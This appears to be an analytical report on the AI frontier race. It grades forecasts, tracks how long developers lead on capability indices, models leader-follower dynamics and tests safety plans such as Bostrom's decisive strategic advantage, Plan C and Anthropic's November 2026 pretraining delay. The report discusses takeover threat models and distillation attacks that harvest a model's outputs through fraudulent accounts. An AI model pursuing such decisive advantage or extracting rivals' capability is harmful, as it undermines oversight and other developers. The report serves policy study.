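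AI 2027 guessed that competitors would be three to nine months behind the leader, which was right for most of the field but wrong for the runner-up. At the end of August 2026, Google, xAI, Meta and the best Chinese developer were all between 5.9 and 6.8 months behind Anthropic on the ECI, and only OpenAI was level with it. The error matters because the runner-up's distance from the leader determines how long the leader can pause without being overtaken.

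A reader who commented on the grading objected that the company with the lead of zero to two months was not named, and doubted that any company was ahead, since companies had concentrated on different things. This is a fair criticism of both documents. Inventing a company avoids accusing a real one, but it also means that the scenario can't be wrong about who leads.

The same reader doubted that companies would hold back their best models, and estimated that the public was getting the best coding tools only about a month late. That seemed reasonable in February, but in April Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, about nine months before OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 in the story.

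*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded the scenario again in August and called the six-month Chinese lag "basically right". The ECI pointed to about four months, but the update said this might understate the gap, because it would imply that a Chinese model as good as Mythos Preview already existed, which the update doubted. Kimi K3, released in July, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, so six months was close. The scenario's 12% for China's share of computing power also seems about right, as Epoch estimates about 10% for the chips built since 2022.

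Their least accurate prediction in this area was about the Chinese government's reaction. They wrote that Beijing had not yet consolidated its AI projects as the scenario predicted, and that they would probably have heard if it had.

The prediction was not yet overdue in August if its deadline is adjusted for the slower pace of events. According to the August grading, events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Mid-2026 was about 15 months after publication, and at 75% of the scenario's speed those 15 months take 20, which moves the deadline to December 2026 (calculated here). But Beijing's decisions don't necessarily move at the same pace as benchmark scores, and adjusting deadlines this way can postpone a miss for a long time. The table above keeps the original date.

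The speed of progress matters to the lead because, in AI 2027, OpenBrain stays ahead by automating research. In February the scenario's authors found that AI was speeding up research less than they had predicted. They said in August that this was partly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start. The evidence is a mix of staff surveys and experiments with conflicting results. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff put the speed-up in their coding at four times, on average, while Kokotajlo's estimate of the current speed-up was two times. A leader gains an advantage only if its speed-up is greater than its rivals', and there was no sign of that yet in August 2026, when two companies were level on the ECI.

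On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. An intelligence explosion is a period of rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI improves AI. The group had lengthened its timelines in 2025, but the update returned to the year in the title of its original scenario, *AI 2027*.

### Grading your own forecasts

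Most people who grade these forecasts are grading their own. Marcus called all seven of his predictions for 2024 "pretty much right on the money", with a possible qualification for o3, which OpenAI announced that December.

Some of Marcus's predictions deserve the praise. GPT-5 didn't arrive in 2024, although many people expected it, and by late summer four American companies were within three points of one another on the ECI. But his forecast of 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level was too low if that level means GPT-4's training compute, because Epoch's data contain more than 20 such models from over ten companies. His prediction of "no massive advance" is harder to defend, because in 2024 OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 brought the two largest jumps in the ECI's record up to June 2026. Marcus had used GPT-5 as the yardstick for an advance, but the advance came from models with other names. It also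 gave OpenAI 194 days in first place, which counts against his prediction that nobody would have much of a moat.

For 2025 Marcus again predicted no durable technical advantage, this time with medium confidence. He was right about the American leaders, but at the end of the year the frontier was at 155.1 points and no Chinese model had yet passed o3's 147.1. Patel and Nishball were more accurate about Europe in 2023, when they wrote that it would fall behind for lack of investment in chips. No European developer has come near first place on the rankings since.

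Tunguz gave the forecast of a Google "surge" full marks, and the whole list of ten 7.85. The evidence for Google included Gemini 3, a fast smaller model, open-weight models and video models in the global top three. This is accurate, but "surge" doesn't specify a measure, and a company with so many products will always do well in some of them. The forecast clearly succeeded on Arena, but on the ECI Google led for 45 days of 2025 and OpenAI led for the other 320.

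The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them the following year. Of the 69 graded since 2018, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if the partly right predictions count as half. The report grades its own predictions, but its published list of misses is useful because readers can check which kinds of prediction fail.

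In the current version of their SemiAnalysis article, Patel and Nishball put Google on a clear path to 20 times GPT-4's computing power by the end of 2024. In the opening reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation as *Google Gemini Eats The World*, the figure is 100 times. SemiAnalysis most likely corrected the number after publication, though the repost may be wrong. Either way, the current page gives a more modest forecast than the one some people saw in 2023.

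The list of predictions being scored can also change. In February, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, and in August it estimated 70% to 90%. Between the two estimates, it removed some old predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025. One of these, a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, was among the worst misses, as the best actual score by then was 74.5%. The project disclosed the removal, and there are sensible reasons to stop counting expired predictions, but part of the increase may still come from the shorter list.

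### What share prices can and can't predict

Share prices might be useful as forecasts of which developer will lead, since investors back their opinions with more money than all the prediction markets combined. Three large price movements can be used to check this.

On 8 February 2023 Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8%, taking about $100 billion off its value. Google had just announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, and an advertisement for it contained a factual mistake about a space telescope. The day before the fall, Microsoft had presented a new version of Bing built on OpenAI's technology. The fall was a reasonable response to that week's news but wrong as a forecast that Google would drop out of the race. The shares had recovered by May, and Google has since led both the ECI and Arena. Investors can't have been predicting Arena rankings, though, because Arena didn't exist yet.

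In 2025 Alphabet's shares rose instead, gaining 62% by 23 December, by Tunguz's figures, as Gemini recovered. It is unclear how far this was a successful forecast, because nobody can tell from the price how much of the rise was about the quality of the models. In September a judge decided that Google could keep its Chrome browser, and the shares jumped. Google's cloud business and Gemini's audience were also growing. Fortune (2025) reported 650 million users of the Gemini app in November, against 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. OpenAI was first on the ECI for most of the year, but it had no publicly traded shares to compare.

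Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, a loss of almost $600 billion in market value, the largest any company had suffered in a day. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek-R1, which had been public for a week. They feared that if a Chinese company could train a model this good cheaply, AI developers would need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

The forecast implied by that fear was wrong. Tunguz estimates that the largest cloud companies spent $315 billion to $350 billion on data centres and equipment in 2025, having forecast that they would pass $125 billion. By 23 December, Nvidia's shares were up 35% for the year. But the fall in Nvidia's share price was not a forecast of model rankings. Nvidia sells to nearly every developer, so its share price would be much the same whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google came first, as long as they all kept buying.

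Alphabet's share price is an even worse guide to who investors expected to lead, because Alphabet also earns money from its rivals' success. Kan and colleagues put Gemini sales at an annual rate of $12 billion in the second quarter of 2026. They expected Google's cloud business to be taking in over $73 billion a year from other companies' AI by the end of 2027, plus $120 billion from selling TPUs. In the same article, they gave Google no chance of ever leading again and forecast that growth in its cloud business would add about $3 to Alphabet's earnings per share in 2027. An investor who agreed with them would have had reason to buy Alphabet's shares while expecting Anthropic or OpenAI to have the best model.

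## Why leads closed, and whether the causes still operate

The monthly rates calculated earlier are based on the assumption that rivals will keep catching up for the same reasons as before. Reasoning models are the best case for identifying those reasons, because OpenAI revealed the idea on a known day and six other developers followed within about six months.

### How reasoning models spread

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) outlined the method and listed o1's results, including a score that would put it among the top 500 US students in a qualifier for the national mathematics olympiad. OpenAI had taught the model to work through a chain of thought using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Scores kept rising with more of this training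 and more time to think.

OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. CSET remarked that OpenAI had published little about how the training worked, so outsiders had to guess. One guess was that the model had learned from step-by-step reasoning written by people.

| Date | Model | Days after o1-preview | What the developer made public |
|---|---|---|---|
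| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | 69 | A chatbot that showed its reasoning |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 77 | The parameters, little on training |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | 98 | Visible reasoning, little on training |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | The parameters and the training recipe |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot) | 130 | A paper on the training, no parameters |
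| 17 February 2025 | Grok 3 (xAI) | 158 | Test scores, little on training |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 165 | Visible reasoning, little on training |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 194 | Little on training |

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google all had reasoning models out before anyone published a recipe. They knew that the result was possible and roughly which method had produced it, and that seems to have been enough. (Some of them may have been working on the idea already, and the dates can't show how much the announcement added.)

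*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described the recipe. DeepSeek first trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples, so the human-written reasoning in the earlier guess turned out to be optional. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. To fix this, DeepSeek started over, training first on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then repeating the reinforcement learning with a reward for sticking to one language. It then had the model produce many answers and trained it on the good ones. A last round of reinforcement learning made the model more helpful and less harmful.

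xAI and Anthropic released their reasoning models 28 and 35 days after this paper, which is probably too soon for it to have made much difference to them. It must have helped smaller groups and later models more.

In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to take the lead, according to an article on the legal and security website Lawfare. The article concludes that when a leader speeds up, it often makes its competitors faster too.

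This channel has narrowed because the leading American companies now publish little about how they train their best models, though Chinese developers still describe many of their methods. But the first developers to follow o1 didn't need a paper, and companies still announce their results, sometimes for models that nobody outside the company can use. Anyone who heard about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 learned that a model could find software flaws on its own.

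Knowing what is possible doesn't guarantee catching up. Meta could read everything that DeepSeek could and had far more chips, yet Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, was not a reasoning model.

### People who change employers

Researchers also take what they know with them when they change companies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the start of 2021, and three years later their Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long run in first place. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired several OpenAI researchers, including Trapit Bansal, who had worked on o1. Meta's next big model, Muse Spark, was six points behind the frontier, about half as far behind as Maverick had been. Meta was also spending heavily on computing power, so the hires don't explain all of the improvement.

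These cases suggest that staff moves take most of a year or longer to affect the rankings. Nothing suggests that they have stopped. Jeff Dean and three senior colleagues left Google in August 2026, and their start-up's models will presumably draw on what they know.

### Chips, money and export controls

The companies that took the lead from one another could all afford to train frontier models, and they often bought from the same suppliers. Google even sells its own AI chips to Anthropic. A company that sells its chips to a rival is unlikely to gain a lasting lead from better chips.

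Budgets could still become more unequal. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd calculated that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year at the time of writing. OpenAI's was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. More revenue buys more computing power, which makes better models, which bring in more revenue. If one company keeps growing three times as fast as the next, it should eventually be able to outbid everyone.

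RAND has modelled a similar loop between blocs of countries, tracking how advanced each bloc's AI is, how widely the bloc uses it, and how much hardware and capital it has accumulated. The blocs converge under some conditions, but under others the gap grows until the follower can no longer close it. This happens either because advanced AI speeds up further AI progress directly or because wide use of AI pays for more investment.

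But no AI company has yet grown that fast for long enough. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's growth had slowed to about 47% a quarter by the third quarter of 2026, which is a little under fivefold a year. Being big hasn't protected anyone so far either. OpenAI had the most popular chatbot throughout and still lost first place on the ECI repeatedly.

In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argues for export controls on chips. It calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and credits the democracies' large lead in computing power to American and allied innovation and to the controls. It also warns against making it easier for China to catch up. The argument has some force, since the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022.

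But with that advantage already in place, the best Chinese models were roughly half a year behind in summer 2026. DeepSeek trained V3, the base for R1, on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with an earlier version of the controls. The controls may explain why no Chinese developer has led, and a bigger difference in computing power may yet lengthen the gap. They can't change the base rate much, because every change of leader on the ECI and Arena has been between American companies, which can all buy the chips. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from controls on its Chinese competitors.

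### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions. They object when a competitor distills them, because the competitor gets some of the capability without most of the cost.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw over 16 million exchanges from Claude. In September, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese developers and called distillation the core of their strategy.

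The advisory's evidence is weaker for DeepSeek's R1, the best-known case. It lists twelve American models that it says DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. At least eight came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they could only have been used for later versions. Three of them, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August 2025 or later, after the period the advisory describes. DeepSeek's researchers told Nature's referees that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though its base model was trained on web pages that contained AI-written text. OpenAI also hid its models' chains of thought, which would have made them hard to copy.

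The agencies report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3, and a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes months to train, so Moonshot must have used Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training. Those answers could have improved K3's coding and agent work a good deal, but K3 needed a strong base model first.

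Copying has since become harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates from early evidence that new safeguards have cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. The safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, according to *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. If Chinese developers depended on distillation as much as the agencies believe, their models should start to fall further behind in 2027.

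Two reasons for doubt are that Anthropic can only count the harvesting it detects, and that copiers can buy conversations with American models from third parties. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes such purchases as much harder to stop than direct attacks. China has also threatened countermeasures if America tries to constrain Chinese AI models. Like export controls, limits on copying mainly affect the gap between American and Chinese developers. Nobody has shown that Google or OpenAI needed Claude's outputs to pass Anthropic.

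### Release dates and unreleased models

OpenAI has lost first place on the ECI to another company six times and had won it back five times by early December 2026. Each return took less than three months. A frontier model takes months to train and test, so OpenAI must have had each replacement well under way when it was overtaken. Part of every public lead therefore depends on which company released a model most recently.

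Companies can also bring a release forward. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI to improve ChatGPT, and the press reported that OpenAI had moved up the release of GPT-5.2. It came out 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro.

All of this depends on companies releasing their best models. A developer that kept its best model to itself could use it to build the next one, and rivals would have no outputs to train on and perhaps no idea what was possible. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes, notes that AI companies have stronger models than the public ones and run them with something like 10,000 times more computing power than an ordinary customer. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.)

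But a company earns much less from an unreleased model, and it needs the revenue for chips. So far the delays have been short. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by June the public could use Fable 5. Rivals have unreleased models too, so a long private lead requires the leader to hold back more than they do.

### AI that does AI research

Automated research is the strongest reason to think that the old rate might stop applying. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the argument of people who expect one actor to dominate. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, they argue, the pace depends on the quality of those systems and no longer on human experts. The leader has the best systems, so it improves fastest, and even a small lead grows until nobody can close it.

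AI systems are doing more of the work. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. It is the second-highest level on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured this. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Over 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous.

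A company that uses its own model to grade its models' contribution isn't an ideal source. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided an outside check, based on eleven weeks of work with internal data. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this from continuing over the next year.

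The speed-up was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers, a less quoted figure that matters more for the lead. If Anthropic is accelerating more than the field, its lead should grow. But METR gives two other possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than others do. In the first case, Anthropic has no special advantage. METR can't settle the question publicly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

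The economist Parker Whitfill has given the best reply to the argument about growing leads. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without paying for the earlier steps. OpenAI would need to stop customers from using GPT-8 this way, and Whitfill doubts that anyone has explained how it would. The reply fails if OpenAI never releases GPT-8, so the argument depends on how long developers withhold their models.

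The kind of automation matters too. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a paper by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill for the research group Forethought, distinguishes AI that improves AI software from AI that also designs better chips or builds more chip factories. Improving software requires no new factories, so a single company could do it in secret. The other two need chip designers, manufacturers and power suppliers, so many more companies and countries would share the gains.

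### A model of a leader and a follower

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a way to put numbers on the dispute. Gan, an economist, measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's monthly progress is

own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second part is diffusion, everything the follower learns from the leader, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. A developer's own research speeds up as its computing power doubles every six months and as its AI improves. With the same computing power, research at 1 is ten times as fast as at 0. The leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1. The follower starts six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. None of these inputs was measured. Gan took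 several from the AI Futures Project and chose the rest to fit targets, including that the follower takes 12 months to catch a leader that stops.

The next table shows results calculated for this report by running Gan's equations forward with both sides going at full speed. In the middle row, there is no diffusion. In the last row, there is also no diffusion, but the follower has the same computing power and research productivity as the leader.

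| Follower | Follower's capability when the leader reaches 1 | Months behind by then |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's starting assumptions | 0.35 | 4.9 |
| No diffusion | −0.01 | 19 |
| No diffusion, equal research speed | 0.61 | 1.9 |

In the first row, the follower's lag shrinks from six months to 4.9, but the gap in capability grows elevenfold, from 0.06 to 0.65. Progress is so fast by the end that five months covers most of the scale, so people who expect automated research to widen leads and people who expect followers to keep up can both be right in this case. Measuring the lead only in months would miss the wider capability gap, which matters most.

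The middle row shows that without diffusion, a six-month lag becomes a year and a half. The last row shows that a rival with equal resources stays close even if it learns nothing from the leader. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are probably closer to the last row than the middle one, while a Chinese developer cut off from both chips and American models would be closer to the middle one.

Gan's model is of limited use for forecasting who will be first, because in all three rows the follower never passes a leader that keeps going. Real followers have done so repeatedly, usually with a new method or a better-timed release. The model also assumes that the follower absorbs a tenth of the gap however large it gets, which may overstate how much a developer several generations behind can absorb.

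### Signs that the old rate no longer applies

Each sign in the table has a past value and a threshold, so anyone can check it against public data. The dates follow from the ECI record given earlier, and the scores should come from a single version of the index.

| Sign | Record so far | The old rate is in doubt if |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's unbroken run on the ECI | At most 216 days since GPT-4's run | Anthropic's run since 9 November 2026 continues past 13 June 2027 |
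| Spread of a new method | Three rivals had a reasoning model 98 days after o1-preview | Fewer than three rivals have matched a comparable advance after six months |
| Speed-up from automated research | 1.9 times at Anthropic, 1.4 times for all developers together | Outsiders test two leading developers in the same way and their ranges don't overlap |
| Delay before release | About two months from Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | The leader uses a model for over six months before the public gets one as good |
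| Time for a Chinese model to pass an American leader | At most 9.4 months since GPT-4 | No Chinese model has passed Claude Fable 5 by 22 March 2027 |

Reaching the threshold would be more surprising on the ECI than on Arena. The ECI's leader has changed at a rate of about 30% a month since early 2024, which gives a developer only about an 8% chance of leading for seven straight months. If Anthropic's run lasts until June, it would be fairly strong evidence that the rate has fallen. The same test is nearly useless on Arena. If Google led at every month-end from October 2026 to June 2027, that would be the longest run on record, but a run that long would have had a 29% chance even at Arena's old rate of 14% a month.

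A big lead in points is also a poor predictor of how long the lead will last. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, it was nearly 13 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most recent leader from another company, but Google passed it 98 days later.

The last two signs could also be misleading. A developer can withhold a model for safety reasons while its rivals' models are just as good, so a long delay is a useful sign only if outside testers find that the withheld model is well ahead of everything its rivals have. And if Chinese developers were slower to catch up, that would be little evidence about the race between the American companies, and the old rate is based entirely on changes of leader among those companies.

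## Plans that depend on one developer staying ahead

Several plans for managing very powerful AI rely on the leading developer to stay ahead of everyone else, slow down for safety or set an example. Each of these roles requires a lead of a certain size at a certain time, so the record of past leads is a fair test of the plans.

### Five plans and what they assume

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* asks whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technology and other resources to dominate the world. The answer depends on how long the takeoff lasts, which is the time AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. If it lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, rivals will keep pace. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome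 is possible. The advantage therefore requires a lead over the second project that is longer than the takeoff. Bostrom was analysing a danger more than recommending a course of action, but later plans have borrowed the idea that the first project to build such a machine may decide what happens next.

The plan in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) depends on a country staying ahead. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to secure its AI laboratories against Chinese spies and eventually run the work as a government project. A large lead would then let it pause during the most dangerous period to work on safety. Aschenbrenner thought having a lead of two years instead of two months could be decisive, because two months would leave no room for safety. In its policy paper supporting export controls, Anthropic proposes a milder version of this plan and urges democracies not to squander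 their lead.

*AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, includes a Plan C in which a careful company has the leading role. The project recommends Plan A, a deal between the United States and China. Timewell, a Japanese company, lists the alternatives in its summary as sabotaging China (Plan B), using some of the lead for safety work (Plan C), racing at full speed (Plan D) and halting indefinitely (Plan S). Plan C suits a leader that is one to twelve months ahead of its competitors. It makes the most of a limited safety budget but doesn't promise a high degree of safety. It assumes that the leader is willing to give up its lead and that a few months of safety work usefully reduce the risk.

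Anthropic's own plan, the "Race to the Top", depends less on being ahead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as showing that responsible practices are possible and getting competitors to copy them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks the plan works best from first place but still works to some extent from behind.

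Of these plans, only OpenAI's 2018 charter covers the case where the company making the promise is not the leader. OpenAI promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously gets close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. AGI means highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. OpenAI repeated the promise in a later post on planning for AGI.

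### The premises against the record

The figures in the last column come from the ECI record given earlier.

| Plan | Lead it assumes | Closest figure in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | Longer than the takeoff | Another developer beat each record-setting model after a median of about three months |
| National lead | About two years over China | Chinese developers took 4.3 to 9.4 months to pass American leaders released since June 2024 |
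| Plan C | One to twelve months over the next company | The same median of three months, and never more than 216 days since GPT-4 |
| Race to the Top | None, but a place near the frontier for years | Anthropic led on 17% of days since GPT-4's release and was five months behind in August 2025 |
| OpenAI's charter | A rival ahead of OpenAI when AGI is close | Rivals passed OpenAI six times, and OpenAI was back in first place within three months in five of them |

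With a typical gap of three months, the leader gains a decisive advantage only if the takeoff is shorter than that or the leader can do something irreversible before the second project catches up. A gap of a few months can still be a large gap in capability. In Gan's model, when the leader surpasses human scientists in every field, the follower is less than five months behind but only about a third of the way to that level. Benchmarks can't settle whether five months of such superiority would be enough to dominate the world.

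Aschenbrenner's premise looked sound in June 2024, when the best Chinese model had just matched GPT-4, more than a year after its release. Seven months later DeepSeek released R1, and since then the American lead has mostly been between four and nine months. That is closer to the two months Aschenbrenner considered useless than to the two years he hoped for. Tighter security at the laboratories might not have preserved the longer lead, because OpenAI's announcement of o1 prompted several rivals to start work on reasoning models before anyone had published how to build one.

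The assumption that the United States would be ahead has held throughout, but no single company controls that lead. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were about level, and both were roughly six months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If Anthropic alone had stopped for six months, OpenAI would have carried on, and the American lead over China would have been much the same. Only the government, or the two companies together, could have used that lead to make time for safety work.

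Plan C has the opposite difficulty. One company can use its own lead, but that lead is usually short and easy to misjudge. o1's lead over the last rival model to have been first was equivalent to about eleven months of progress at the usual trend. OpenAI could have decided to spend half of that time on safety testing before its next release, but Google passed o1 after little more than three months.

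Anthropic's plan fits the record best because it requires the company only to be a serious contender. Anthropic has been one since early 2024, and it ranked first on the ECI at the start of December 2026. The plan also depends on competitors copying good behaviour and not behaving as well without the example, which can't be tested with rankings. Amodei points out that the White House has since advocated steps like Anthropic's embedded evaluators, outside testers who get roughly the access that employees have. This is some evidence that the example matters, though Amodei has a stake in that conclusion.

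The plan's drawback is that a strong competitor makes everyone hurry, and Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade because Anthropic pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and its idea of good safety is still far from adequate. If influence also works from second place, as Amodei says, Anthropic could keep most of it without trying to be first. But Anthropic and OpenAI have been within a point of each other on the ECI, and a company can't aim for second place that precisely.

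OpenAI's promise has a different weakness, in that several projects can meet its trigger at once. Each can have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, and if progress is fast enough, all of them will have one. The charter also leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is "value-aligned". Being overtaken on a benchmark clearly isn't enough to trigger the promise. OpenAI regained the lead within three months in five of the six cases, so it would have been odd to close its own programme because of a benchmark result.

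The promise may no longer be in force. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside. In them, OpenAI expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This gives a group of developers the job that the charter gave to the frontrunner. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

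### Whether a leader can know that it leads

A developer can use its lead only if it knows it has one. The ECI's margin of error equals about eleven weeks of progress, so public scores can't show whether a company is six weeks ahead. Which developer leads also depends on the measure. In September 2026, OpenAI led the ECI, while Anthropic led Arena and the Intelligence Index.

Each company knows how good its own unreleased models are but has to guess about its rivals'. This probably makes them all underestimate their leads, because a rival might always have something better in reserve. A company that underestimates its lead will hurry when it could have waited, while one that overestimates its lead will wait too long and lose it.

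Evaluators working inside several companies could compare unreleased models, if the companies let them share their findings. But better information may not make anyone safer. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a simple model of teams that can finish sooner by skimping on safety. In this model, the danger rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about one another's progress, because a team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to take more risk. A team with a long lead would have a reason to take less risk, but long leads have been rare.

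### What a six-week delay costs

If a leader four months ahead of its nearest rival stops for six weeks while its rivals carry on, it loses about a third of its lead (42 of about 122 days). At 14 ECI points a year, that is 1.6 points (42 × 14 ÷ 365) of a 4.7-point lead. The next table repeats the calculation for other gaps (calculated here).

| Nearest rival is behind by | Lead in ECI points | Share that six weeks uses | Lead afterwards | A comparable past gap |
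|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 138% | none, the rival is 12 days ahead | Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2026 (20 days) |
| 2 months | 2.3 | 69% | 19 days | OpenAI and Google, end of 2025 (52 days) |
| 4 months | 4.7 | 35% | 80 days | o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days) |
| 6 months | 7.0 | 23% | 140 days | Anthropic and the best Chinese developer, August 2026 |
| 9 months | 10.5 | 15% | 232 days | o3 and the first Chinese model to pass it |

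A six-week delay can use up a seventh of a company's lead over one rival and all of its lead over another. The company might stay comfortably ahead of Chinese developers but lose its lead over a competitor in San Francisco.

A lead of a given number of points lasts less time when progress is faster. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discusses METR's estimate that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. If the whole frontier moved at 28 points a year, a lead of 4.7 points would last two months, and 69% of it would be gone after six weeks.

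The number of rivals matters because the leader has to stay ahead of all of them. If each rival is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to eight months behind, the average lag is still four months, but the nearest of several rivals will usually be closer than that.

| Rivals | Average distance of the nearest | Chance that none passes during a six-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 months | 83% |
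| 2 | 2.7 months | 68% |
| 3 | 2.0 months | 57% |
| 5 | 1.3 months | 39% |

With five rivals, each four months behind on average, the leader is more likely than not to lose first place during the delay. The calculation treats the rivals as independent, but they buy the same chips and pick up the same ideas. Their progress therefore probably speeds up and slows down together, and the number of rivals matters somewhat less than the table suggests.

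### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic has now tried something like this. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (its trained parameters). He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from the teams that advance its models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

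Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Those gaps agree well with the record, and the arithmetic above supports his view that six weeks is very substantial.

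But that arithmetic leaves out the progress Anthropic made during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The researchers keep working during the delay, and the later training run can use what they learn.

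If the estimate is right, the delay shortens Anthropic's four-month lead by about 2% instead of a third. Anthropic then gives up much less than it seems to, and the rest of the world gains much less time. Anthropic still gets six more weeks to secure the weights before there is a new model to steal, regardless of when dangerous capabilities arrive. The estimate of two or three days also leaves out the effect of moving 100 people to other work, which may slow Anthropic down more than the delay does.

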